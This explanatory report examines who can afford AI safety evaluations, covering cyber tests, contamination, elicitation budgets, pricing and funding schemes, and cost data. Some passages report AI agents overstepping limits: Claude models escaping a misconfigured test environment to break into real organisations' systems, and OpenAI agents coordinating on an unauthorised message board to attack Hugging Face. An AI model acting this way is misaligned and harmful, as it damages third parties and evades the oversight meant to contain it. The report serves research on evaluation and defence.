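# Equitable access to AI safety evaluation tools: who can test, at what cost and on whose terms

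## What safety testing requires and who has to obtain it

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model has dangerous abilities, behaves unsafely or has safeguards that fail. Companies that build the most capable models run many such tests before each release, and other developers are increasingly expected to do the same. Some of what a good test requires is free online, but some is in practice available only to companies with a lot of money or the right contacts. Access to evaluation tools is equitable to the extent that developers with neither can still get their models tested properly.

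Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability), tests whether its models would help somebody carry out a cyberattack. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports four cyber benchmarks and red-teaming of the safeguards (deliberate attempts to make a model behave harmfully, to find weaknesses). Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house, some on the version with safeguards and some on the version without. It also engaged outside evaluators, which are people or bodies that test a model they did not develop. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported five cyber benchmarks, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately tested the model in simulated networks.

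The other is an imaginary company of ten people. It has downloaded an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and has fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to answer questions from network administrators. The company wants to publish the result. It is a smaller developer, meaning a start-up, university, nonprofit or company that trains or adapts models without a frontier developer's budget.

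The company cannot simply rely on the original model's test results. A position paper, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), warns that safety properties do not automatically carry over to derivatives. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared eight publicly available relatives of a small Llama model with the standard version, which has had safety training. On questions about cyber misuse, one fine-tuned model gave safe responses about 30 points less often than the standard version, while another did about 16 points better. The average loss was 4.8 points, but it comes entirely from the worst fine-tune and a raw version that predates the safety training. Without those two, the average is a small gain. The results varied so widely that nobody could have predicted a given derivative's behaviour from its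 parent's results.

### One evaluation from start to finish

"Helps with cyberattacks" is too vague to test, so the developer first has to choose a specific threat. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) did this in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They distilled over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks into seven typical attack chains, then used breach records and expert interviews to find the bottlenecks, the stages that take an attacker the most time or skill. A model that makes a bottleneck easy is a bigger worry than one that speeds up a stage anybody could already manage. The ten-person company has no archive of breaches, but it can read the published framework and use its choice of threat.

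Testing also requires tasks. A common kind is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. A longer kind is the cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks from end to end. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks and several ranges, including "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. A set of tasks with rules for running and scoring them is called an evaluation suite.

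Because anyone can download a public suite, its questions or answers can enter a model's training data. The model may then score highly only because it has seen them before, a problem evaluators call contamination. The usual defence is a held-out test, whose questions stay secret so that nobody can train on them. Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 unpublished challenges from an outside firm for this reason. Defense One (2026) reports that a voluntary programme at the US standards agency NIST similarly gives models blind data to process, at first for image analysis in fields such as genomics. Secret tests can still become too easy. In May 2026 AISI found that the newest models succeeded nearly every time on even the longest of its short tasks, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

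To run the tasks, the developer needs an evaluation harness, software that feeds tasks to a model, runs its tools, and records and scores the results. Free harnesses exist, and using one spares the developer many mistakes, but the settings still affect the scores. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested 26 models on a cybersecurity benchmark whose published rules cap the number of messages. A model that hit the cap scored zero on the whole task, including the parts it had already passed, so the benchmark partly measured whether models could finish within the cap.

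Cyber tests also need a sealed environment, and even rich developers get this wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the open internet through an outside contractor's misconfigured environment and broke into the real systems of three organisations, although the prompt stated that they had no internet access. Anthropic lists the precautions that were missed, which include checking every network path beforehand and watching the logs in real time. A company of ten may have no staff to spare for either.

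Then the developer has to draw out the model's full ability, which the field calls elicitation. A model can fail a task because the prompt was clumsy or because it ran out of tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes). AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that models solved about 8% of its short cyber tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed "The Last Ones" with less than 30 million. Raising one recent model's budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the tasks it could reliably handle from those that take a person about 40 minutes to those that take about four hours. An underfunded test therefore makes a model look safer than it is.

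Elicitation goes further for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a developer should test for the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. OpenAI used what it called its "field-leading training stack" to fine-tune the larger model for biological and cyber harm, and concluded that the model still stayed below its threshold for high risk. The ten-person company has no comparable training stack, but some of the people who download its model might.

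Scoring a capture-the-flag task is easy because the model either returns the hidden text or does not. Longer answers need a human grader or a second model acting as judge, and someone has to check that model's scores against human marks on a sample. Testers also have to choose which statistic to report. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 ten rollouts, or complete attempts, at "The Last Ones". *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the whole attack in one rollout. The average describes what a user would typically see, but a defender probably cares more about the one success.

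These numbers are hard to interpret without a human baseline. AISI sorts its 70 tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 suit a technical person with little security background, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert of ten years or more. It estimates that "The Last Ones" would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Producing such figures means paying scarce specialists to attempt or judge the tasks.

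The last step is an outside check of the result, because a developer's good report on its own product persuades few people. An audit is an outside assessment of a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria, and it may include new tests of the model. Anthropic could support its own finding on automated AI research with a consistent one from METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The ten-person company first has to find an evaluator willing to take it on. Non-exclusive access would help it most, because any developer that met published conditions could then use a test or tester on the same terms.

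### What can be copied and what cannot

The company needs test content, software, computing power, skilled people, the right kind of access to the model, and an outside evaluator whose findings others accept.

Software and public test suites cost almost nothing to copy, and one developer's use doesn't reduce what is available to others. Economists call such things public goods, as opposed to club goods, which members share and outsiders cannot use. Written guidance is as easy to share. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft guidance for developers as well as outside evaluators, and suggests that automated tests may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Held-out tests are also easy to copy, but each copy is another chance for the questions to leak, so the owner either runs the test itself or decides whom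 to trust with a copy.

Computing power is the clearest example of an input that nobody can copy, because a developer uses it up with every rollout and must pay again for the next. Skilled people are in some ways harder to get, because they take time to train however much money is available. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, writes that most AI development teams lack dedicated safety expertise. The claim is plausible, though he has an interest in making it because his company makes a testing tool for such teams. His study is also an example of a cheap test. It sent 250 automatically generated prompts to 20 models and used another model to score the responses. Such a test can reveal that a model gives out phishing advice, but not whether it could work its way through a company's network.

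The ten-person company has white-box access, meaning access to the model's internal workings as well as its inputs and outputs. Because it has downloaded the weights, it can inspect and retrain its model as freely as Anthropic can its own. A start-up that builds on a closed model through the provider's paid service usually has only black-box access, which is limited to inputs and outputs. It ordinarily cannot switch off the provider's safeguards to test how the model behaves without them.

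Outside evaluators may be the scarcest input, because a reputation takes years to earn and each evaluator has limited staff. Willison (2026) noted that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in tests involving the same contractor, Irregular. This suggests that the pool of specialist cyber testers is small and that the largest companies are already drawing on it, although all four may simply have liked Irregular's work.

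*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls it an open question which items evaluators with few resources should put first. A developer that cannot afford everything therefore has no agreed way to decide what to drop. The guide also gives a demanding rule of thumb, that evaluators should use 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning prompts and settings and keep only the remainder for the final score. On a benchmark of 41 tasks, the size of the public one in the Kimi K3 assessment, this leaves eight to twelve, which is too few to tell a modest difference from luck.

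### Whose model, and what counts as access

People use "access to evaluation" for two different problems. A developer may want its own model tested but lack the means, or outsiders may want to test someone else's model and need the developer's permission or at least a working copy. In the Kimi K3 assessment, an example of outside testing, two governments examined a Chinese company's model and published their findings four days before the date the company had set for releasing the weights. Better rights for outside researchers would not directly help a ten-person company that already has the right to test its own model but lacks the staff and computing power. The two problems are connected because a small developer may look to an outside evaluator for a credible check, and an evaluator that has poor access to models or is fully booked with frontier work is of little use to it.

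*Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) distinguishes between a model's availability and its accessibility. Anyone could download Llama 3 405B, for example, but many could not afford to run it. According to the paper, turning availability into access takes resources such as computing power, technical usability such as a simple interface, and utility, for instance whether the model works in the user's language. The same distinction applies to safety tests. A free suite of cyber tests is of little use to a company with nobody who can build a sealed network or read the logs.

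Institutions may be unable to run safety tests even when the hardware requirements are modest. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes an evaluation of AI for fetal ultrasound for which hospitals in five African countries supplied scans. The analysis ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, yet the African sites took no part in the design or the analysis. According to the paper, they lacked expertise, institutional capacity and the authority to decide. Well-funded bodies also face limits. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted.

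### Why smaller developers might matter, and the reply

Access to safety testing matters partly because small companies' models can do harm. In AISI's tests, the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, so a small company can start from a quite capable model. Once a developer releases a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards and spread copies, and the developer cannot withdraw the model or see who is using it. Testing therefore has to happen before release to be useful, but it is hard to tell how often it does. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models, and found that over 90% covered architecture and evaluation metrics, while safety-critical categories had large gaps. Some of those developers may have tested their models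 without reporting it.

The other reason is competition. A sealed test network costs about the same to build whether a company has ten customers or ten million, so if buyers or lawmakers insist on thorough testing, newcomers will find it hardest to afford. The requirement could then protect incumbents, even though that was not its purpose.

The reply is that testing effort should be proportionate to a model's capability and risk. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), from OpenAI, gives extra weight to differential harm, the change in malicious capability relative to what people can already get. By this measure, a fine-tune of a tiny model warrants almost none of an expert's time, since any serious attacker would download a more capable model. Expert testers are also scarce, so testing the fine-tune would take time away from examining frontier models.

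For catastrophic misuse this seems broadly right. Putting every small chatbot through a 100-million-token range would be silly. But each new model is compared with whatever is already in circulation, and that baseline rises with each release, so a series of models could each add a little ability and all pass. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards without adding any ability, which matters for ordinary users who never set out to remove them. Catching this takes a much cheaper kind of test, and Han and Takahashi did it with fifteen public benchmarks.

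Proportionality does not resolve the concern about competition, though. A challenger that trains a near-frontier model on a fraction of the usual budget is among the developers that most need deep testing, and its smaller budget will not make the tests cheaper. That burden depends partly on who decides what testing is adequate. Adan and colleagues observe that organisations that already have the infrastructure have done most of the drafting of minimum standards for independent evaluation. They were writing about evaluators in Africa, but a start-up would have much the same complaint about having to meet standards written by its largest competitors.

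## Economic theory of who builds tests and who may use them

Economists use two properties to distinguish private, public and club goods. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep out people who have not paid. Bread is both, so it is a private good. National defence is neither, so it is a public good. Cable television is excludable but not rival, so it is a club good. *Social Goods*, a collection of definitions from the non-profit KEI, quotes Paul Samuelson's 1955 version, in which individual consumption of a private good adds up to the total, while each person's consumption of a public good equals the total.

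Among the inputs to safety testing, released harness code is close to a public good, secret test questions are a club good, and computing power is a private good. An expert's time is also a private good, but who benefits from it depends on how she spends it. A virologist who spends a day attacking one company's model helps that company, but if she spent the day writing test questions, any number of developers could use them.

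Developers lack these inputs for different reasons. The market will supply computing power to anyone who can pay, so a small developer mainly needs money or credits. Money may help less with expert hours in the short run, because if the number of qualified testers is fixed, grants to small developers will mostly raise testers' fees. A test that would benefit everyone may never be built, because each developer would rather someone else built it.

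Even free code does not serve everybody equally. Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter by the economist James Buchanan, uses the example of a fire station, which is equally available to the whole town but protects the nearest houses best. Somebody also has to choose where to put it. Similarly, a free test suite built around the abilities of frontier models is available to a company fine-tuning a small chatbot, but is less useful to it than to a frontier developer.

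### Why too few good tests get built

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models the shortage formally. In the model, a benchmark score equals an AI model's true quality plus a systematic bias plus random noise. The noise has variance σ²/B², where B is the benchmark's validity, so halving the validity quadruples the variance. Validity comes from questions near the limit of what current models can do, since a question that every model passes or every model fails does not help distinguish between them. Leaked questions contribute less to validity. A planner acting for society would spend on validity until an extra dollar produced only a dollar of benefit. A private producer captures only a fraction α of that benefit, so it spends less.

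This conclusion follows almost directly from assuming that α is below one, so it matters what determines α. A test that anyone can download earns its builder little. Keeping the test secret raises α by letting the builder charge for it, which makes the test worth building, but it also creates the access problem because the builder can turn people away.

Esposito and Zhang also assume that hard questions keep getting more expensive as models improve, because few experts can write them. Their evidence is pay data on over 1,000 professionals from micro1, a platform that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation. The professionals earned more per hour there than in their main jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This is consistent with experts being scarce, but a pay gap on one platform cannot show how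 fast the cost of a good test rises.

### A pricing example

In a hypothetical example, a test costs $500,000 to build and $10,000 each time a developer uses it. Ten richer developers would each pay up to $60,000 for it, and ten poorer ones up to $15,000, so nobody would build it alone. If all twenty split the cost equally, the total is $700,000, or $35,000 each. The poorer ten drop out at that price, leaving the other ten to split $600,000. Each would then pay $60,000, the most they would accept. Yet the test is worth $750,000 to the twenty together, $50,000 more than it costs to serve them all.

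That $50,000 comes entirely from the developers who dropped out, since each of them values the test at $5,000 more than the cost of one use. No single price can capture it, because these developers drop out at any price above $15,000, and at $15,000 the builder is $400,000 short.

*Pricing Electronic Journals* (Varian, 1996) describes the same problem for a digital document that costs $7 to produce and nothing to copy. One reader would pay up to $5 and another up to $3, so the document is worth making, but no single price covers its cost. Charging the first reader $4.50 and the second $2.50 does cover it. The builder of the test could likewise charge some developers $57,500 and others $12,500, which covers the full cost and leaves every developer $2,500 better off. Different subsidies can bring in the same twenty developers at very different costs to the funder.

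| Arrangement | Each richer developer pays | Each poorer developer pays | Developers served | Outside money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price, no subsidy | $60,000 | drops out | 10 | none |
| Price by ability to pay | $57,500 | $12,500 | 20 | none |
| Price of $35,000, with $20,000 vouchers for the poorer ten | $35,000 | $15,000 | 20 | $200,000 |
| One subsidised price | $15,000 | $15,000 | 20 | $400,000 |
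| Funder pays for construction | $10,000 | $10,000 | 20 | $500,000 |

Paying for construction gives $500,000 of benefit to the richer ten, who would have bought the test anyway, and only $50,000 to the poorer ten. Since admitting the poorer ten is worth $50,000, a $400,000 tax-funded subsidy makes sense only if raising and spending the money wastes less than 12.5 cents per dollar.

Charging by ability to pay avoids all this, but the seller has to know which buyers can pay more. Varian suggests using a visible trait, such as whether the buyer is a university or a business. He also suggests selling an inferior version at a lower price, as airlines do with economy seats. That seems a bad idea for safety tests, since the cheaper version might miss the danger the developer needs to find.

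*Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman, 2002) studies pricing when the seller cannot see what buyers would pay, nobody has to take part and fees must cover the cost. It opens with Samuelson's complaint that there is no reason to shut any family out of a television programme, since letting one more family watch costs nothing. But if people willing to pay little were charged less, those willing to pay more would pose as low payers, and fees would no longer cover the cost. With many users, a simple fixed fee does almost as well as any more complex scheme. The published version, Norman (2004), allows different fees for different groups when a buyer's identity reveals something about willingness to pay, and supports average-cost pricing when it does not. A seller may therefore shut out poorer developers because it has to cover its costs, rather than out of greed or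 incompetence.

The result does not hold if outside money is available or if somebody can force people to take part. Norman also assumes that the cost of providing the good grows with the number of people who might share it. If the cost stays fixed as that number grows, a tiny contribution from each person can be enough. The $500,000 would come to $50 each if 10,000 developers shared it. Tests for frontier models have far fewer than 10,000 potential customers, but basic tests for chatbots might have that many.

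So far the example has counted only what developers would pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that much of the harm falls on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images. Suppose that testing a poorer developer's model would prevent $20,000 of expected harm to third parties. Admitting the ten poorer developers is then worth $250,000 instead of $50,000. Even testing a developer that would pay nothing would be worthwhile, because the $20,000 exceeds the cost of a use. But a seller that has to break even on each customer would not serve that developer.

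This assumes that the developer acts on a bad result, but some developers would rather not get one. The report also notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. A developer in that position might turn down a free test unless a law, a customer or an insurer required it.

### Why a secret test wears out

A pure public good is not used up when more people use it. A FindLaw reference article on the theory of clubs describes how extra members lower the average cost of a shared good but eventually cause crowding, which makes the good partly rival. For a secret test, the crowding is the added risk that each new user might leak it.

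If each user independently has a 2% chance of leaking the questions, the chance that the test stays secret is about 82% with ten users (0.98^10) and 67% with twenty (0.98^20). If a leak forces the owner to spend another $500,000 on a replacement, admitting the poorer ten adds about $75,000 to the expected cost. That is more than the $50,000 their admission was worth, so the owner has a legitimate reason to keep them out. Once the $20,000 of harm per developer is counted, however, admitting them is again the better choice.

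Independence is a doubtful assumption, because developers that share a cloud host or a contractor could all leak through the same breach. If each user's risk stays at 2%, the probability that the test stays secret is 98% if every leak would come from one shared breach, and 60% if at most one user could ever leak. The independent case is therefore close to the worst one. But a shared host is a more attractive target, which could raise each user's risk above 2%.

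That 2% probably matters more than the correlation. If it applies to each use and every developer tests three models, the test survives with probability 0.98^60, about 30%. The risk also need not be equal across developers. The owner can run a small company's open-weight model on its own machines without showing the company any questions. When the owner tests a closed model through the developer's service, the questions pass through the developer's servers, where somebody could record them, so the rich members of the club may pose the greater risk.

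Esposito and Zhang favour keeping the questions in use secret while publishing the procedures, including how the benchmark works, who wrote the questions and how the owner checks for contamination. The owner could also publish its admission rules, which would let a small developer see whether it qualifies without revealing any questions.

### Who should build which test

Governments that want more tests also have to decide who should build them. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describe four routes:

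- A government AI safety institute builds the test itself. This suits classified material and keeps AI companies at a distance, but it is expensive and does little to develop outside evaluators.
- The institute builds the test jointly with experts it hires. It gains their specialised knowledge and can still use classified information, but has to pay for the coordination.
- An institute or an AI company gives grants to third parties, who work independently. They can experiment and repeat each other's work, with less quality control.
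- AI companies build the test. They have the expertise and can do it cheaply, but they are testing products they want to sell.

The paper mentions nine criteria for choosing among them, but its numbered lists contain eight. Four concern the risk: how rare the necessary subject expertise is, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent the test is, and whether the builder has good reason to want the harm prevented. The other four concern the method: how much model access it requires, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily others could verify that the finished test works. The worked examples also consider how uncertain the risk is and how standardised the method is.

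Thurnherr and colleagues decide who should build each test in two steps. They first identify who is capable of building it, then choose the most suitable of these by speed and independence. Where a builder's interests differ from the public's, they also consider whether a public body would notice that the test did not work. A test for detailed bioweapon instructions may need classified data and deep access to the model, so they would assign it to a government institute. For studies of how much a model helps people with unclassified biology, they would fund several third parties and perhaps also require AI companies to build verifiable tests. They propose the same for cyber tests that need only black-box access.

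The framework builds on a 2024 paper by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* studied nine evaluation regimes in other industries. It found that public bodies, or private ones they appointed, tended to do more of the work where the risks were high and the information sensitive, but that too much public involvement could make a regime less efficient.

Third-party evaluators also face conflicts of interest, according to Thurnherr and colleagues, because an evaluator that depends on contracts from AI companies has reason to please them. The researchers suggest that public bodies could negotiate model access on the evaluator's behalf, which might reduce that dependence. They also distinguish paying for tests from running them. Arguing that AI companies should pay most of the cost, because they gain the most from advanced models, does not imply that the companies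 should run the tests.

For public tools, the paper recommends free software such as AISI's harness Inspect, research interfaces that give outsiders deeper access to models, and money and computing power for academics. It also proposes tools for checking whether a test works. These could be especially useful because they would let a public body accept tests from companies it does not trust.

None of the listed criteria concerns who may use the test. An institute could follow the procedure and produce an excellent test that only a handful of companies take. If equitable access is a goal, the list should include the builder's willingness to serve other developers, alongside cost and urgency.

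### Who should pay

Public funding is the standard remedy for the undersupply of a public good, and a government at least has a reason to count harm to outsiders. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) argues that the next generation of evaluation infrastructure will need more money than anyone has invested so far. But public funding makes everyone depend on one budget, and Thurnherr and colleagues warn that a safety institute could become a single point of failure if public spending falls. A test also loses its value soon after its maintainers lose their funding, because newer models become too capable for its questions to measure their abilities.

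A consortium of AI companies would have plenty of expertise and could share secret tests under one contract, but its members would also decide what to test and whom to admit. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a company gains more from steering a benchmark towards what its own models do well when more depends on that benchmark. Admission may be the bigger problem. In the pricing example, letting in the poorer ten at $12,500 each cuts a richer member's bill by only $2,500. If that member expects the newcomers to take more than $2,500 of its profits, it will vote to keep them out. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a compulsory variant, in which AI companies must buy insurance from a mutual they own, which draws them into a joint venture on safety research. That would stop companies from leaving the work to others, but the largest members might still control the venture.

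Philanthropists can pay for tests that nobody would buy, and they have no model to sell. The main objection is that a grant for one project does not sustain a testing team. Adan and colleagues found that project funding in Africa had produced good individual evaluations, but no organisation there had publicly documented having all three of a permanent team, a mandate of several years and its own computing power. Kenya's AI safety institute had the first two. A small developer needs a testing team that will still exist to retest its model after the next update. Longer grants would help, but a few foundations would then decide whose models get tested.

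A paid market could grow quickly and respond to what developers need, but there is good evidence from environmental auditing of how it can fail. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting plants chose and paid their own auditors, and audits often sold for less than it cost to take the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on 473 plants. For half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool and rechecked a random sample of their readings. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. The new system cut such reports by 80%, and the plants polluted less.

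The experimenters introduced the changes together, so nobody can tell which of them produced the results. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a finding about a model, although *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests a similar check, in which a second auditor repeats an audit with the same access. The paper also warns that auditors may refuse the riskiest models because a lawsuit could cost them far more than they earn in fees. Even a perfectly honest market would leave out developers who cannot pay.

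A levy on large developers could cover the construction costs. In the example, a levy of $50,000 on each of the richer ten pays for construction, and everybody then pays $10,000 per use. The richer ten each pay $60,000 in total, the same as when the others were shut out. This is pricing by ability to pay, except that nobody can decline. Compulsion stops companies from waiting for others to pay, but it also removes the best evidence that the test is worth its cost, because a levy keeps funding a bad test that voluntary buyers would abandon. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a board with many members from outside the industry for a body overseeing auditors, and a similar board might provide some discipline here.

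On theory alone, a mixture looks best. Large developers would pay for building the tests through a levy, users would pay the running costs, and someone other than the developer would choose the evaluator. Developers that cannot afford even the running costs would still need a subsidy.

### What theory cannot settle without data

The case for any of these remedies depends on numbers that cannot be derived from theory alone. If the poorer developers would pay only $9,000, excluding them wastes nothing unless harm to third parties is counted. If each use costs $30,000 because it takes a week of expert time, covering the cost of building the test will not bring them in, and a subsidy has to pay for the use itself. Leak rates are especially hard to measure because people who leak test questions rarely disclose it.

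Simulations can suggest what to look for. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, funders and 51 customer groups. They measured the gap between a model's benchmark score and how well it served the customers whose needs the benchmark matched. When language models played the companies, switching from public to secret benchmarks narrowed the gap on ten of thirteen benchmarks and widened it on three. It widened on the clinical benchmark, for example, because the secret version gave extra credit for general reasoning, which the simulated companies had developed further than medical knowledge.

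Dave and colleagues state that the simulation does not predict how any real market will behave. Scoring weights that they chose by hand partly determined which benchmarks got worse. The simulation also has the same six companies throughout, and because none can enter or fail, it cannot show whether secret tests keep newcomers out.

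## Cost records of safety tests and investigations

In the pricing example, a test cost $500,000 to build and $10,000 per use. Published costs range from a few dollars to run a test to enough to bankrupt a start-up for an investigation. Many of the test costs appear in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an accounting by the EvalEval Coalition, a research group that studies how people evaluate AI.

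### What benchmark runs have cost

EvalEval took its figures from benchmark papers and a live leaderboard. Most are the cost in dollars of running one model or agent through one complete benchmark. Where a paper gave hours on a graphics processor (GPU), EvalEval priced them at $2.50 an hour for an Nvidia H100 and $1.50 for the less powerful A10. It did not adjust for the year, so the figures mix 2022 prices with 2026 ones. It also counted some costs inconsistently. The RE-Bench figure, for example, covers GPU time but not tokens.

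| Benchmark | What the cost covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One language model, 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 |
| GAIA | One agent, general assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent, 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| RE-Bench | One agent, 7 AI research tasks | $140 to $840 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent, 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
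| PaperBench | One agent, 20 research papers to replicate | about $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models on 9 benchmarks | about $40,000 |

Most of these are capability benchmarks, not safety tests. A developer could pay for all of them and still not know whether its model would help somebody make a weapon, or whether its safeguards work. RE-Bench and MLE-Bench are the closest to safety tests because they measure how well AI can do AI research, which frontier developers treat as a potentially dangerous ability. The prices still help in estimating what safety tests cost, since testing an agent for safety also requires tokens, GPU time and grading.

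Before testing involved AI agents, Stanford's HELM evaluation of 30 models cost roughly $100,000. Stanford reached some of the models through paid services, while the open models took between 540 and 4,200 GPU-hours each.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the most expensive agent cost $32 per problem and the cheapest cost 8 cents.

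PaperBench is expensive because each of its 20 tasks is a research project. An agent built on OpenAI's o1 used about $400 of tokens per paper, or $8,000 in all. A smaller model, o3-mini, then graded the work against 8,316 criteria for $66 per paper, or $1,320 in all. GPU time added a few hundred dollars. Grading with o1 instead would have cost about $830 per paper, twice as much as running the agent. Because many groups could not afford the full benchmark, OpenAI also made a version that skips running the code and costs about $4,200.

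### Why bills for the same test differ

Token prices explain part of the difference. In EvalEval's comparison, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents. One attempt at AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones" requires 30 million tokens. If these were all input tokens, the attempt would cost $450 at the Opus price and $3 at the Flash price. Output tokens cost more, though providers often discount text that a model has already read.

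The cost of a test also depends on the scaffold, the set of prompts and control code that lets a model work as an agent, taking steps and using tools. Many scaffolds send the whole history of the task back to the model at every step, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input bill, before any discount. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, for example, the model has read 420,000 tokens after 20 steps and 1.64 million after 40. EvalEval cites a $22,000 study by Exgentic in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations.

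Paying more does not reliably produce a better result. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 web tasks, one agent cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. The agents used different models and scaffolds, so the scaffold's contribution cannot be determined from this comparison. But safety testers trying to find the most a model can do cannot choose a scaffold by price and have to pay to try several.

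An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single run is weak evidence of its reliability, and repeating the test multiplies the cost. EvalEval cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent's score could fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. Running each test eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, and PaperBench's from $9,500 to over $75,000.

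Safety testers often need to repeat runs because an attacker may need only one success. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task on 5% of attempts. A single run would miss this ability 95% of the time, and eight runs would miss it 66% of the time (0.95^8). A tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At $1.84 a run, this costs $109 per task, or about $5,400 for 50 tasks. At $32 a run, the 50 tasks would cost over $94,000.

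Some of this spending buys bad data. On two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, errors in the test environment affected roughly 40% of runs. In the original version of the customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. A small developer that pays for the runs but not for someone to read the logs could easily miss problems like these.

### What an incident costs to investigate

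In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Two of the investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, a safety research organisation.

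The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 of model credits. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to examine, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Dividing the credits by the transcripts gives about $300 each, although some of the credits went to other analysis and experiments. At $150 an hour, three people working eight-hour days for six days would cost only $21,600, not counting the writing.

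OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR took no payment for the work. Stan (2026) adds in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The $400,000 is the credits' retail value, and they probably cost OpenAI less to provide. An investigator without free credits would have to pay full price.

Grants of this size are apparently not unusual for METR. METR (2026) disclosed that a thief used its stolen credentials for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits, which were covered by another grant from a model developer. An evaluator's budget can therefore understate what the same work would cost an organization without such grants.

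OpenAI's own inquiry was much larger. According to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026), the company said in August that it had used 3 million GPU-hours to investigate. At EvalEval's rental price for an H100, that would cost $7.5 million. A ten-person company is unlikely ever to have an incident of this size, because it could not afford to run tens of thousands of agents. Still, 40 transcripts at $300 each would cost it $12,000.

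### Vulnerabilities and human comparisons

The best secret questions for a cyber test are zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Chris Canal, chief executive of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a single zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that his company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the zero-days alone for a test with ten of them would cost $500,000 to $1 million.

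This is one executive's estimate, and prices surely depend on the software. A zero-day loses its value as a test once the software's maker learns of it and publishes a fix, so an evaluator that reports flaws responsibly has to keep buying new ones. One frontier developer told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save money, but it would run the test on other people's systems, which seems a poor way to test safety.

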